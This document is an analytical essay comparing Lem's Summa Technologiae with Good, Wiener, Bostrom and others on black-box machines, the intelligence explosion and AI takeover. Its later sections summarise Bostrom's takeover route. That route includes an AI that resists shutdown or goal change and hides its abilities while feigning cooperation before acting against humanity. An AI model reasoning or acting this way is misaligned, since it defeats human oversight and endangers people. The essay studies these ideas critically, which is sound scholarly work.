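Lem compares two ways of approaching a jump over a ditch. A conventional engineer would first measure gravity and the strength of his muscles, then work out the movements of his body and the control processes in his cerebellum. An unorthodox cyberneticist would simply jump. Lem regards the brain's activity during the jump as extremely complicated mathematics, which the jumper carries out without being able to write it down. To write it down, he would have to translate the wordless language of nerves and chemistry into symbols, which is the job of different parts of the brain. Lem therefore wants an amplifier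 that turns inputs into solutions as directly as the jumper's nerves move his legs, without ever formalizing or explaining anything.

This is a good argument that people can use a skill without a theory of it, but a much weaker argument that they can build something with that skill without one. The jumper did not construct his nervous system, and evolution took an enormous amount of time to produce it. Lem raises this objection himself. He thinks a technological version of evolution would need at least hundreds of thousands of years, and he says nobody knows how to begin. People will have to look everywhere, he says, from living cells to the molecular engineering of solids. He still declares that "we are halfway there", because people know what they want and know from nature that it can exist.

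Lem also claims that a black box of this kind cannot be programmed with an algorithm, by which he means a complete prescription that lets someone predict every later stage of a process. In his view, societies and brains have no algorithm because they can respond differently when a situation recurs. But he agrees that their behavior is determined, so the difference must come from a change inside them, such as a memory of the first occasion. An ordinary computer program can also store what has happened to it and respond differently next time.

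In today's broader sense of "algorithm", a black box can have one after all. Its builders might understand every line of its learning procedure and still be unable to explain what it has learned. Lem doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge, perhaps because he expected the breakthrough to come from chemistry or biology rather than from a program. He gives no general reason why a program couldn't produce it.

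### How much of this is Lem's own?

Lem acknowledges that the amplifier is Ashby's idea, and the comparison with machines that multiply muscle power is Ashby's too. Lem is therefore repeating Ashby's general claim that people can build something more intelligent than themselves. If a later writer makes the same claim, that does not show that Lem anticipated it.

Lem's black box is only partly new. In the preface to *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which Lem cites, Ashby already speaks of "Black Box theory", by which he means the study of existing systems that are only partly open to observation. Lem turns this into a way of building things, asking people to create a box that is closed from the start. Ashby had already built a machine, the Homeostat, whose successful settings he could not have listed in advance. But he understood the principle by which it searched, while Lem is prepared to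 build a machine without that understanding.

Ashby's argument is better because he can explain why a simple procedure might find something its designer could not, and roughly how long this would take under different assumptions. Lem has an existence proof (the brain) and a list of places to look. When Lem wonders how anyone could compress billions of years of evolution, he does not use Ashby's calculation, which would have helped him because it shows how much faster a search becomes when partial successes survive.

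Lem's best contribution is probably the jumper, along with the suggestion that making a machine put its knowledge into words could be an unnecessary burden. Related ideas had already appeared elsewhere. John von Neumann, who died in 1957, had suggested in his last lectures that the language of the nervous system might differ from that of mathematics. Good had said in his 1959 lecture at IBM that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. Lem probably never saw that lecture, so he and Good seem to have reached the same idea independently, although Good did so first.

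### Wiener and Samuel argue about checkers

Lem's ciliates were a curiosity, but Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM had already outplayed its programmer. Wiener used it as his main evidence in a May 1960 article in *Science*, where he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief gave people false comfort, because they inferred from it that they could interfere with a machine whenever they liked.

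Wiener describes a simple game-playing program that scores every possible move on things like the pieces gained and how freely the remaining pieces can move. It multiplies each of these by a fixed weight and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have most closely matched wins rather than losses, and plays on with those. After ten to twenty hours, one such program was clearly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it kept the same strategy when the board was nearly empty.

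Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He argues that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. The dispute reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces a headline in which IBM experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over man's world.

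Wiener and Samuel were partly arguing about different things. Wiener's evidence was about ability and foresight. The program played better than Samuel and made moves that surprised him and others. Samuel was talking about where the program's aims came from, and he could be right that they all came from him. But if his slogan is only about aims, it is not an objection to machines more intelligent than their builders. The method he put in for improving the weights led to better play than his own. Checkers is only one game, and its clear rules and unmistakable result are the conditions in which Ashby's kind of selection works best.

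Samuel's dilemma about magic and the will is weaker still. Ashby and Lem both treated the brain as a mechanism, so they would have accepted the second option. Lem says outright that everything in the brain's neural network reduces to mathematical processes.

Two decades later, in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still rejected Wiener's fears as "almost paranoid". But by then he disagreed with Wiener about the danger of machines, not about their abilities. He wrote that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he expected computers to remain much simpler than brains, and that computers had since exceeded those expectations, above all in handling information. Samuel now expected them to take over many tasks once considered exclusively human.

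### Does it matter if nobody understands the machine?

At this point in the *Summa*, Lem is relaxed about building something nobody understands. He sees it as the next step in a process that began with the division of labor, which has long separated people from knowledge of how their tools work. He compares the black box to the centipede in the fable, which starved because it stopped to work out how it moved its legs. He thinks neither the amplifier nor its constructor will know how it finds its solutions, but people will still get the results, which are all that matters to them.

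Wiener was already more worried in 1960. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, understand any machine they build sooner or later, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine could finish its task long before anyone had worked out what it was doing, so to prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to keep up with the machine's performance. He compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Operators might likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it.

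Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), an essay against trying to build AI without understanding intelligence. Among other plans, he criticizes estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs and then building a computer to match. In a dialogue in the essay, Yudkowsky says he has learned enough about intelligence to know what would happen if he tried to build an AI with gaps in his understanding. The other speaker replies that understanding the problem is too hard and that Yudkowsky will never do it. Lem would probably have had some sympathy with this reply. He and Yudkowsky agree that people might build an intelligent machine without understanding it, but they draw opposite conclusions.

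I think the disagreement depends on whether people can judge the results without knowing how the machine produced them. The jumper can see whether he cleared the ditch, and if he fell in, he can climb out and try again. Samuel could also see at once whether his program had won. But an economic policy proposed by a machine may look fine for thirty years and then turn out to be a disaster. Lem's design gives up the chance to examine the reasoning behind an answer, which becomes much more valuable when nobody can check the answer directly.

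Lem soon becomes less relaxed about people not understanding the machines they build. When he introduces the black box, he says its designer will not know how it works mainly because he will have no need to, so presumably somebody could find out if they cared enough. A few pages later he imagines a far more complex box that regulates a whole economy, with harms that he takes very seriously. He says that nobody knows this machine's algorithm "and no one can know it".

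## Did Lem describe an intelligence explosion?

Good expected machines more intelligent than people to design even better ones and so set off an intelligence explosion. Lem also writes about machines that leave scientists behind, but the explosion he describes in the *Summa* is the growth of science since the seventeenth century, and he expected that growth to end.

### Good's argument, step by step

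The famous passage in Good's 1965 paper is only three sentences long. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
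5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is stronger than it looks. A critic might say that a machine could be better than people at design and still fail to improve on itself. But people designed the first machine, so anything far better than people at design should be able to beat it, unless the first machine is already about as good as machines can get. (This reply works less well for a black box of Lem's kind, which people might find by luck.)

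The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Suppose the second machine is one unit more intelligent than the first, the third is half a unit more intelligent than the second, the fourth adds a quarter of a unit, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is two units more intelligent than the first. Or suppose the improvements stay the same size, but the first takes a year, the next two years and the next four, so progress keeps slowing. Good needs a premise about how large the improvements are and how long they take, and the passage doesn't contain one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter criterion for recursive self-improvement, the modern name for this process. Each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems.

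Only the fifth step requires the machine to be docile. An explosion could happen without a docile machine, but people might then need to invent something else to control the machine, if they still could.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to supplying the missing premise. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms had existed for only about a million of them, so he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. If he was right, extra intelligence is cheap around the human level.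 But Good's explosion also requires it to be cheap far beyond Newton's level, and we can infer little about that from the difference between an ordinary baby and Newton.

The essay also contains doubts that the later passage leaves out. Good thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. He also thought a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organize, like a business that has grown too big. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he believed the main hope would lie with specially bred men and women. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

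In this version, Good wrote that science would "unquestionably" (the same word again) develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had. His note to this passage refers to his 1959 lecture and to a page in a statistics journal from 1951, so the idea may be over a decade older than the *Summa*. Another note cites a Polish book on cybernetics and biology by Mieczysław Choynowski, the psychologist whose seminar introduced Lem to Wiener's work. The link to Lem is surprising, but Good cites the book only for the suggestion that a machine that poses problems may be more economical, so it isn't a common source for the idea of an explosion.

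### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom fills the gap in Good's argument with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. When it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain. At first, people supply the effort. Once the system does most of this work itself, making it more intelligent also increases optimization power.

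The outcome then depends on recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power is proportional to the machine's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I² and becomes infinite in a finite time. No real machine could do this, so recalcitrance would have to rise again at some point.

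The equation is true almost by definition, because the only way to measure recalcitrance is to see how much improvement a given effort produces. It still improves on Good's argument, since it shows what someone would have to establish before saying "unquestionably". Bostrom suspects that recalcitrance could be low near the human level, partly because a machine that had learned to read well could absorb whole libraries very quickly.

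### Lem's information barrier

Lem describes science as a channel that carries information from the world to a civilization. Its capacity is limited, and since the seventeenth century people have increased it by recruiting more scientists, which amounts to connecting more channels in parallel. The new scientists produce more information, which takes still more scientists to handle. Lem says the number of scientists doubles every ten years and the number of journals every fifteen.

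This growth can't continue, because there are only so many people. Lem writes that at the current pace, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. His arithmetic is rather loose. Doubling every ten years multiplies the number of scientists by 32 in fifty years, so his claim requires one person in 32 to be a scientist already. He also expects 100,000 journals to become a million by the year 2000, but his own rate gives only a little over half a million. Growth still has to hit a limit eventually, and a few extra decades make little difference to his argument. At that limit, which Lem calls the information barrier or the "megabyte bomb", the exponential curve bends into an S.

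Lem acknowledges drawing on the work of scientists who were anxious about the future. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, had published similar growth curves in 1961 and had also warned of saturation. So the barrier was probably not Lem's own discovery, though he does more than most to imagine how a civilization might respond to it.

To explain why slower science would be dangerous, Lem compares research to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. A group that buys every ticket wins everything, but a group that can afford only half of them might win nothing. This is a poor argument about probability, because the chance that half the tickets include none of the prizes is less than one in 2^1000, about the same odds as in Ashby's example of the thousand wheels. The comparison works better if prizes come in clusters, because abandoning one field could then mean losing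 a whole series of discoveries. Lem thinks something like this was already happening, with so many experts working on rockets and atomic physics that other fields were suffering.

Lem mentions almost in passing that discoveries double only every thirty years, which is his most important figure for the comparison with Good. In that time the number of scientists grows eightfold, so each makes a quarter as many discoveries as before. In Bostrom's terms, the recalcitrance of science was rising quickly, and the optimization power was about to stop growing. Economists have since found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *From Grind to Grasp*, Bloom and colleagues found rising research effort and declining research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

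### Do Lem's machines build better machines?

Lem treats the crisis as a game between civilization and nature, with three possible results. In a defeat, civilization gives up one field of research after another and becomes dangerously specialized. In a draw, it shuts itself inside an artificial world and produces a different kind of information there. To win, it needs channels of arbitrarily large capacity.

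Lem does not think an army of artificial scientists would be enough for a win. He regards it as a rather traditional solution that leaves the structure of science unchanged. The number of these scientists also can't increase forever, so people "can defer a crisis but not overcome it".

Lem goes on to say that a real win would require a radical restructuring of science. He sounds most like Good when he adds that many cyberneticists imagined doing this by building ever greater intelligence amplifiers, which would "quickly leave scientists behind". Readers who know Good's argument can easily infer that each amplifier would design the next, but Lem never says this. He almost immediately drops amplifiers in favor of an "information farm", which would extract knowledge from nature without any brain, as biological evolution does in hereditary material. He calls this the only idea that could break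 through the barrier. He would have had little need for the farm if he had thought that amplifiers would set off an explosion.

Near the end of the chapter, Lem asks whether machines could think beyond the limits of the human intellect. If he had Good's argument in mind, this would be an obvious place for it. He criticizes Ashby's amplifier more strongly here than he did earlier. It can select among a huge number of options, but a scientist sometimes has to guess that an option exists (Lem's example is the idea of quantizing physical processes). Automating this would require a machine that produces theories, which he calls a "gnostic machine", and he admits that nobody could yet sketch one.

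Lem does expect such a machine to exceed human understanding. A theory of society might involve so many variables that nobody could hold its equations in memory. The machine could simplify the theory, but he fears that even the impoverished versions would be too complicated. He recalls the sage who brought a king a library on camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, each of which was too much for the king.

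Good says only that human intelligence would be left behind, whereas Lem describes what this might be like for the people trying to keep up. But Lem uses the gnostic machine to explain society, not to produce a theory of gnostic machines. He also discusses "self-programming", in which a system changes its own instructions as it runs, but he does so to explain how brains and machines search for solutions. He imagines the machines that run the economy becoming more numerous and more capable because the economy needs increasing coordination.

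This is therefore a partial parallel. Lem and Good both think machines could quickly outrun human scientists, but only Good argues that they would do it by designing better machines, and he had published the argument before Lem wrote the *Summa*. Lem went further in *Golem XIV*, which is later and is fiction. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gives a chronology of the idea with an entry for Wiener in 1961 and one for Good in 1965, and nothing for Lem in between. On this subject the omission seems fair. (The entry for Good gets his order backwards, though. Pueyo has a machine improve itself until it becomes ultraintelligent, while Good starts with an ultraintelligent machine.)

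### What Lem's own figures imply

Lem doesn't work out whether artificial scientists could keep knowledge growing exponentially, but his figures allow a rough answer. The following calculation is our own. It uses a standard equation from the economics of growth, where A is the stock of knowledge, L is the amount of research labor and c is a constant:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. If λ is one half, four times as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if new ones get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

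Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, c · L^λ · A^(φ−1). In Lem's account, knowledge and the number of scientists both grow exponentially, so this rate is constant. That is possible only if L^λ grows exactly as fast as A^(1−φ), which means that λ times the growth rate of L equals (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Doubling every ten years is growth of about 6.9 percent a year, and doubling every thirty years is about 2.3 percent. So:

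λ/(1−φ) = 2.3/6.9 = 1/3

If machines do the research and the amount of machine labor is proportional to A, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(λ+φ), and growth accelerates only if λ+φ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this means λ/(1−φ) must be greater than 1, but Lem's figures give a value of only 1/3.

The table shows how long knowledge would take to double, and then double again, if φ is zero and λ therefore equals the ratio. Growth starts at 2.3 percent in every case.

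| Who does the research | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, still doubling every ten years (ratio 1/3) | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Scientists, no longer increasing | 43 years | 87 years | 173 years |
| Machines, with Lem's ratio of 1/3 | 38 years | 61 years | 96 years |
| Machines, with a ratio of 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Machines, with a ratio of 2 | 22 years | 11 years | 5 years |

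With Lem's ratio, machines do much better than a fixed number of human scientists, but knowledge still takes longer and longer to double. The machines defer the crisis without overcoming it, as Lem says, but he thought this was because people couldn't keep increasing the number of artificial scientists. Here the number has no limit, and the crisis still comes because the returns are too poor. With a ratio of 2, knowledge would instead become infinite after 43 years.

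This doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, mainly because a count of discoveries doesn't measure the intelligence of machines. Research on machine design could have much better returns than science as a whole, or much worse. Lem also doesn't explain what he counts as a discovery, and he says that most of the information science gathers contains none.

His figures may make discoveries look harder than they are. When the number of scientists doubles every ten years, universities probably have to recruit less able people, and more of them duplicate each other's work. People could copy the best machine instead of using worse ones, although the copies might still duplicate work.

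Good would probably have objected most to the assumption that machine labor grows only in proportion to knowledge, since a better machine is worth more than one extra worker. If each doubling of knowledge multiplied the effective labor of the machines by more than eight, growth would accelerate even with Lem's ratio of a third. Nobody in 1964 could have estimated that multiplier, so Lem's doubling times can't refute Good, though they do show how much Good was assuming.

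### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Economists can now apply similar equations to AI itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computer chips. They quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that even fully automated AI research may not produce one if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

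In this model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself only if that product is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research, the same ratio as in the calculation above. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, three times Lem's figure. They assume that research inputs triple every year and that algorithmic efficiency does too, meaning that reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before.

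The second is how much research effort each gain in capability adds, which hardly anyone has measured. The third is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for AI models. Their estimate of 6.5 means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Given the first and third quantities, the threshold for the second is that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

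Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold increase in productivity.

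The fourfold figure comes from a survey of the company's own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Research also speeds up less than the engineers' own tasks do, because experiments need computing power as well. Both suggest the true figure is below 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably increasing, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones.

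The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of development, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7 percent and reverse the conclusion. It is therefore hard to have much confidence in either answer. They think the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

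Some of the evidence for a stronger loop concerns research judgment, which Lem thought Ashby's amplifier would lack. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, and perhaps doing it better, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

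Rapid progress alone would not settle the matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) sets a similar threshold, using a ratio that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. Burtsev takes the boost that better AI gives to later research, counting only the part that survives testing and makes it into a new system, and divides it by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. A company below the threshold can still progress quickly by spending more, and a company above it can remain there for a while before anyone notices the acceleration.

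Burtsev also adds a premise about time that Good left out, which is that an improvement can't help with further research until developers have built it into a working successor. In his model, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much money a company spends. If the number is 2 and a new model takes six months, the gain doubles every six months at best. The process may also stop when research becomes harder, well before machines reach any ultimate limit. But several laboratories that are each below the threshold could cross it together if improvements spread between them.

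The main objections to an intelligence explosion concern resources that a machine can't produce by thinking. Cunningham and colleagues warn that better algorithms may help only if computing power for training also increases, and that automated researchers may need more of it for their experiments. The economy might also grow too slowly to pay for this, so that AI developers "run out of GDP" much as Lem expected science to run out of people. Lem never explained why the number of artificial scientists couldn't increase forever, but the cost of chips and electricity would have been a good reason.

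## Did Lem expect machines to seize power, or people to hand it over?

Lem worried about machines having power, but he expected people to give it to them. He writes in the *Summa* that thinking machines will not revolt, and he regards the fear of a revolt as a kind of superstition. But later in the same chapter he describes a society that puts a machine in charge of its economy and has good reason to regret it. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks a machine that improved itself quickly could become far more capable than any government and might take over the world.

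### Bostrom's route to a takeover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom first asks whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Leads of a few months are common, so if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second starts it. In the Cold War races he looked at, the second superpower trailed by about one month in human spaceflight and five years in missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

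A slower transition could also produce a single winner. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, while the rival's AI doesn't do most of the work of improving itself until month fifteen. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, with the gap between them widening once the first passes the top and starts rolling down.

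The leader would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely, but it might choose not to use them. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favored launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected the proposal.

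Bostrom thinks a machine would have fewer reasons to hold back. Human conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the other twenty-five, so everyone has some reason to leave the rules alone. An AI that is a single agent doesn't have this problem. People also rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI's goals might make such a gamble worthwhile. If the machine went ahead, the result would be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. (A democratic world government would be a singleton too.)

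All this explains how a machine could take over, but not why it would try. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) offers two theses about a machine's motives. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could apply to counting grains of sand as well as to curing diseases. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

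Bostrom argues that even a highly intelligent machine might not discover what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, he says, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it would need to understand them. His argument is convincing, but the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

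The second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would calculate fewer of them if someone dismantled it or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would help it calculate faster. It might kill everyone, even without hating them, because people could get in its way and their bodies contain matter it could use.

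A modest goal doesn't necessarily make an AI safe. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. This assumes that the extra checks don't interfere with anything that matters to the AI and that it has no better option.

Bostrom notes that survival is useful only for goals that extend into the future, and that seizing resources may not be worthwhile for a machine that has no easy way to collect them or that faces rivals as powerful as itself. The argument is therefore strongest for a machine that already has a decisive strategic advantage, and considerably weaker for one AI among many.

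*Superinteligentne byty jako źródło egzystencjalnego zagrożenia według Nicka Bostroma* (Kozera, 2021), a Polish review essay, summarizes Bostrom's four-stage scenario. People build an AI that can improve itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then prepares in secret, concealing its abilities and pretending to cooperate. Finally it acts openly, perhaps by destroying humanity with existing weapons or ones it has designed. Bostrom adds that a real superintelligence would probably think of a better plan.

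### How long does a lead last?

The lead is probably the most doubtful part of this route. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought the estimate was too high, since a project wouldn't need half of the world economy if it controlled the right part, such as the armies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output. (That would be ten trillion dollars, roughly an eighth of the total at the time.) After a thousandfold increase, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

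Christiano also expected AI to be better suited to production than to war. He thought that if a company became very rich through AI, a government was more likely to confiscate its assets than the company was to steal everyone else's. He agreed that a very fast change in capabilities could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

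The same readers argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Skeptics pointed to the epidemics and to the many local people who joined the Spanish, mistakenly expecting to do well afterward. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, thought the local allies made the comparison better. An AI might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge afterward. Some people would then have handed over a good deal of power voluntarily, even though the machine was aiming to seize it. Bostrom's route and Lem's may therefore be hard to tell apart as they happen.

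Real leads in AI have so far been short. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most advanced American models by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The leading developer's margin over its nearest competitor can't be longer than that, and it may be shorter if the competitor is another American company.

These figures make it hard to believe that anyone has had a decisive advantage yet, but they are weaker evidence about the future. Seven months is slightly longer than the lead in Bostrom's example, where the lead is enough for a decisive advantage because progress speeds up so much at the end. So the importance of a lead depends on how quickly AI can improve itself, which is as uncertain now as it was when Good made his argument.

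### Why Lem thought machines would not revolt

Lem's denial comes just before he introduces the intelligence amplifier, in a discussion of the myths he thinks every science creates. In his view, cybernetics inherited the medieval myth of the homunculus, an artificial human being. People were arguing passionately about whether anyone could build an electronic brain indistinguishable from a living one. Lem thinks it will certainly be possible but that nobody will do it. He compares this to physicists' ability to turn mercury into gold, which they don't bother to use because the same research also led to nuclear energy, which is far more valuable.

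Lem thinks the fear of a revolt comes from an even older myth, about Satan. He promises that "no Intelligence Amplifier will turn into an Electronic Antichrist". He says both myths mistakenly reduce the activity of thinking machines to something human. Machines might develop something like a personality once they become complicated enough, but it would be as different from ours as a human body is from a fusion cell.

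This is a good objection to many stories about robots, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots rise up much as an oppressed class might. It is weaker against Bostrom, who begins his 2012 paper by warning against the same mistake. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers, which showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than such an alien, which would have evolved and might care about food or its offspring. He also avoids saying that machines have "drives" because the word suggests the kind of inner urge people feel.

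Lem and Bostrom agree that a machine need not resemble a person, but they draw opposite conclusions. Lem infers that it won't turn against people. This follows only if a machine would need a humanlike character to do so, and instrumental convergence is an argument that it wouldn't. The machine that calculates pi has no pride or resentment, but it would still be dangerous. Lem doesn't consider this possibility when he dismisses the revolt. He also says on the same page that machines may develop strange personalities and bring dangers "that we cannot even imagine today", so he can't be sure that a takeover isn't one of them.

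Kozera raises a different doubt about whether Bostrom escapes the human frame. If a machine calculates pi, presumably some person wanted to know the digits, so Kozera wonders whether the goal is really so alien. But even if the goal came from a person, the machine would lack everything else that person cares about, and this is the part Bostrom finds dangerous. (Kozera cites the *Summa* too, though only on the difficulty of predicting the future.)

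Lem's objection can be made stronger. Bostrom's machine has a fixed goal, plans far ahead and deceives its programmers when that helps, much like a human schemer without the emotions. The regulator Lem describes later in the chapter searches for statistical connections and acts on them without any idea of where they lead. If the most capable machines turn out to be more like the regulator, Bostrom's argument about the goals of agents is much weaker. But Lem never argues that they will, and people have obvious commercial reasons to build machines that pursue goals over long periods.

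Wiener made better use of the satanic myth in *God and Golem, Inc.* He noticed that the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* both describe a game between God and the Devil, one of God's own creatures. The game is absurd if God is omnipotent, but if he is merely very powerful, he could lose to something he made. Wiener compares the inventor of a game-playing machine to a creator with limited powers. The comparison was fair, since a checkers program had already beaten its programmer, and it doesn't require the machine to be wicked. When Lem dismissed the demons, he also dismissed the question of whether a creator could lose to his creature.

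### Turing, Good and the governing machine

Alan Turing came closer to predicting a takeover than Lem, Wiener or Good did. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave hardly any argument for this, but he referred to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a writer warns that people are becoming the servants of machines that they feed, repair and help to reproduce, and can no longer live without. The book Turing had in mind therefore describes something much closer to people surrendering power than to the seizure his phrase suggests.

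Wiener had also read *Erewhon* and was less impressed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he credits Butler with imagining that machines could conquer people by using them as subordinate organs. But he warns readers not to take this foresight too seriously, because nobody in Butler's time understood how automata behave.

Good mostly relied on his proviso about docility, without explaining in that passage how to make an ultraintelligent machine docile. Docility would rule out Bostrom's takeover, but not the dangers that worried Wiener and Lem. A docile machine can still serve a tyrant, and a government can depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to overrule its advice.

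Wiener gives his own views on power in his reply to the friar Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics*. *Règne machinal*, by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group critical of technology, reprints the review, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* quotes it at length.

Dubarle's *machine à gouverner* would base its forecasts on information about markets, production and public opinion. He thought this was possible in principle because computers could already handle probabilities, as the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns did. He treated politics as a game in von Neumann's sense. The machine would make the state the best-informed player at every level, and the state could then beat anyone by offering a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

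But Dubarle also thought politics was hard to calculate because its rules change while people play, partly because the players react to what has just happened. He mentioned the Gallup poll, which had got the American election wrong the month before. As far as he could see, there were only two ways to make the game stable enough to calculate. Either most players stay ignorant and a skilled player exploits them, or they have enough good will to leave their decisions to a few people with arbitrary privileges. He feared a world state that would make Hobbes's *Leviathan* look like a pleasant joke.

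Wiener thought the machine was much too crude to take control of humanity on its own, since it had less than a thousandth of a person's independent purpose. He feared that a person or a group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He added that leaders could manage without any machine if their political methods were mechanical enough. In the revised edition of 1954, he claimed that both sides in the Cold War already had a sort of governing machine, made up of groups of people who used game theory to make policy.

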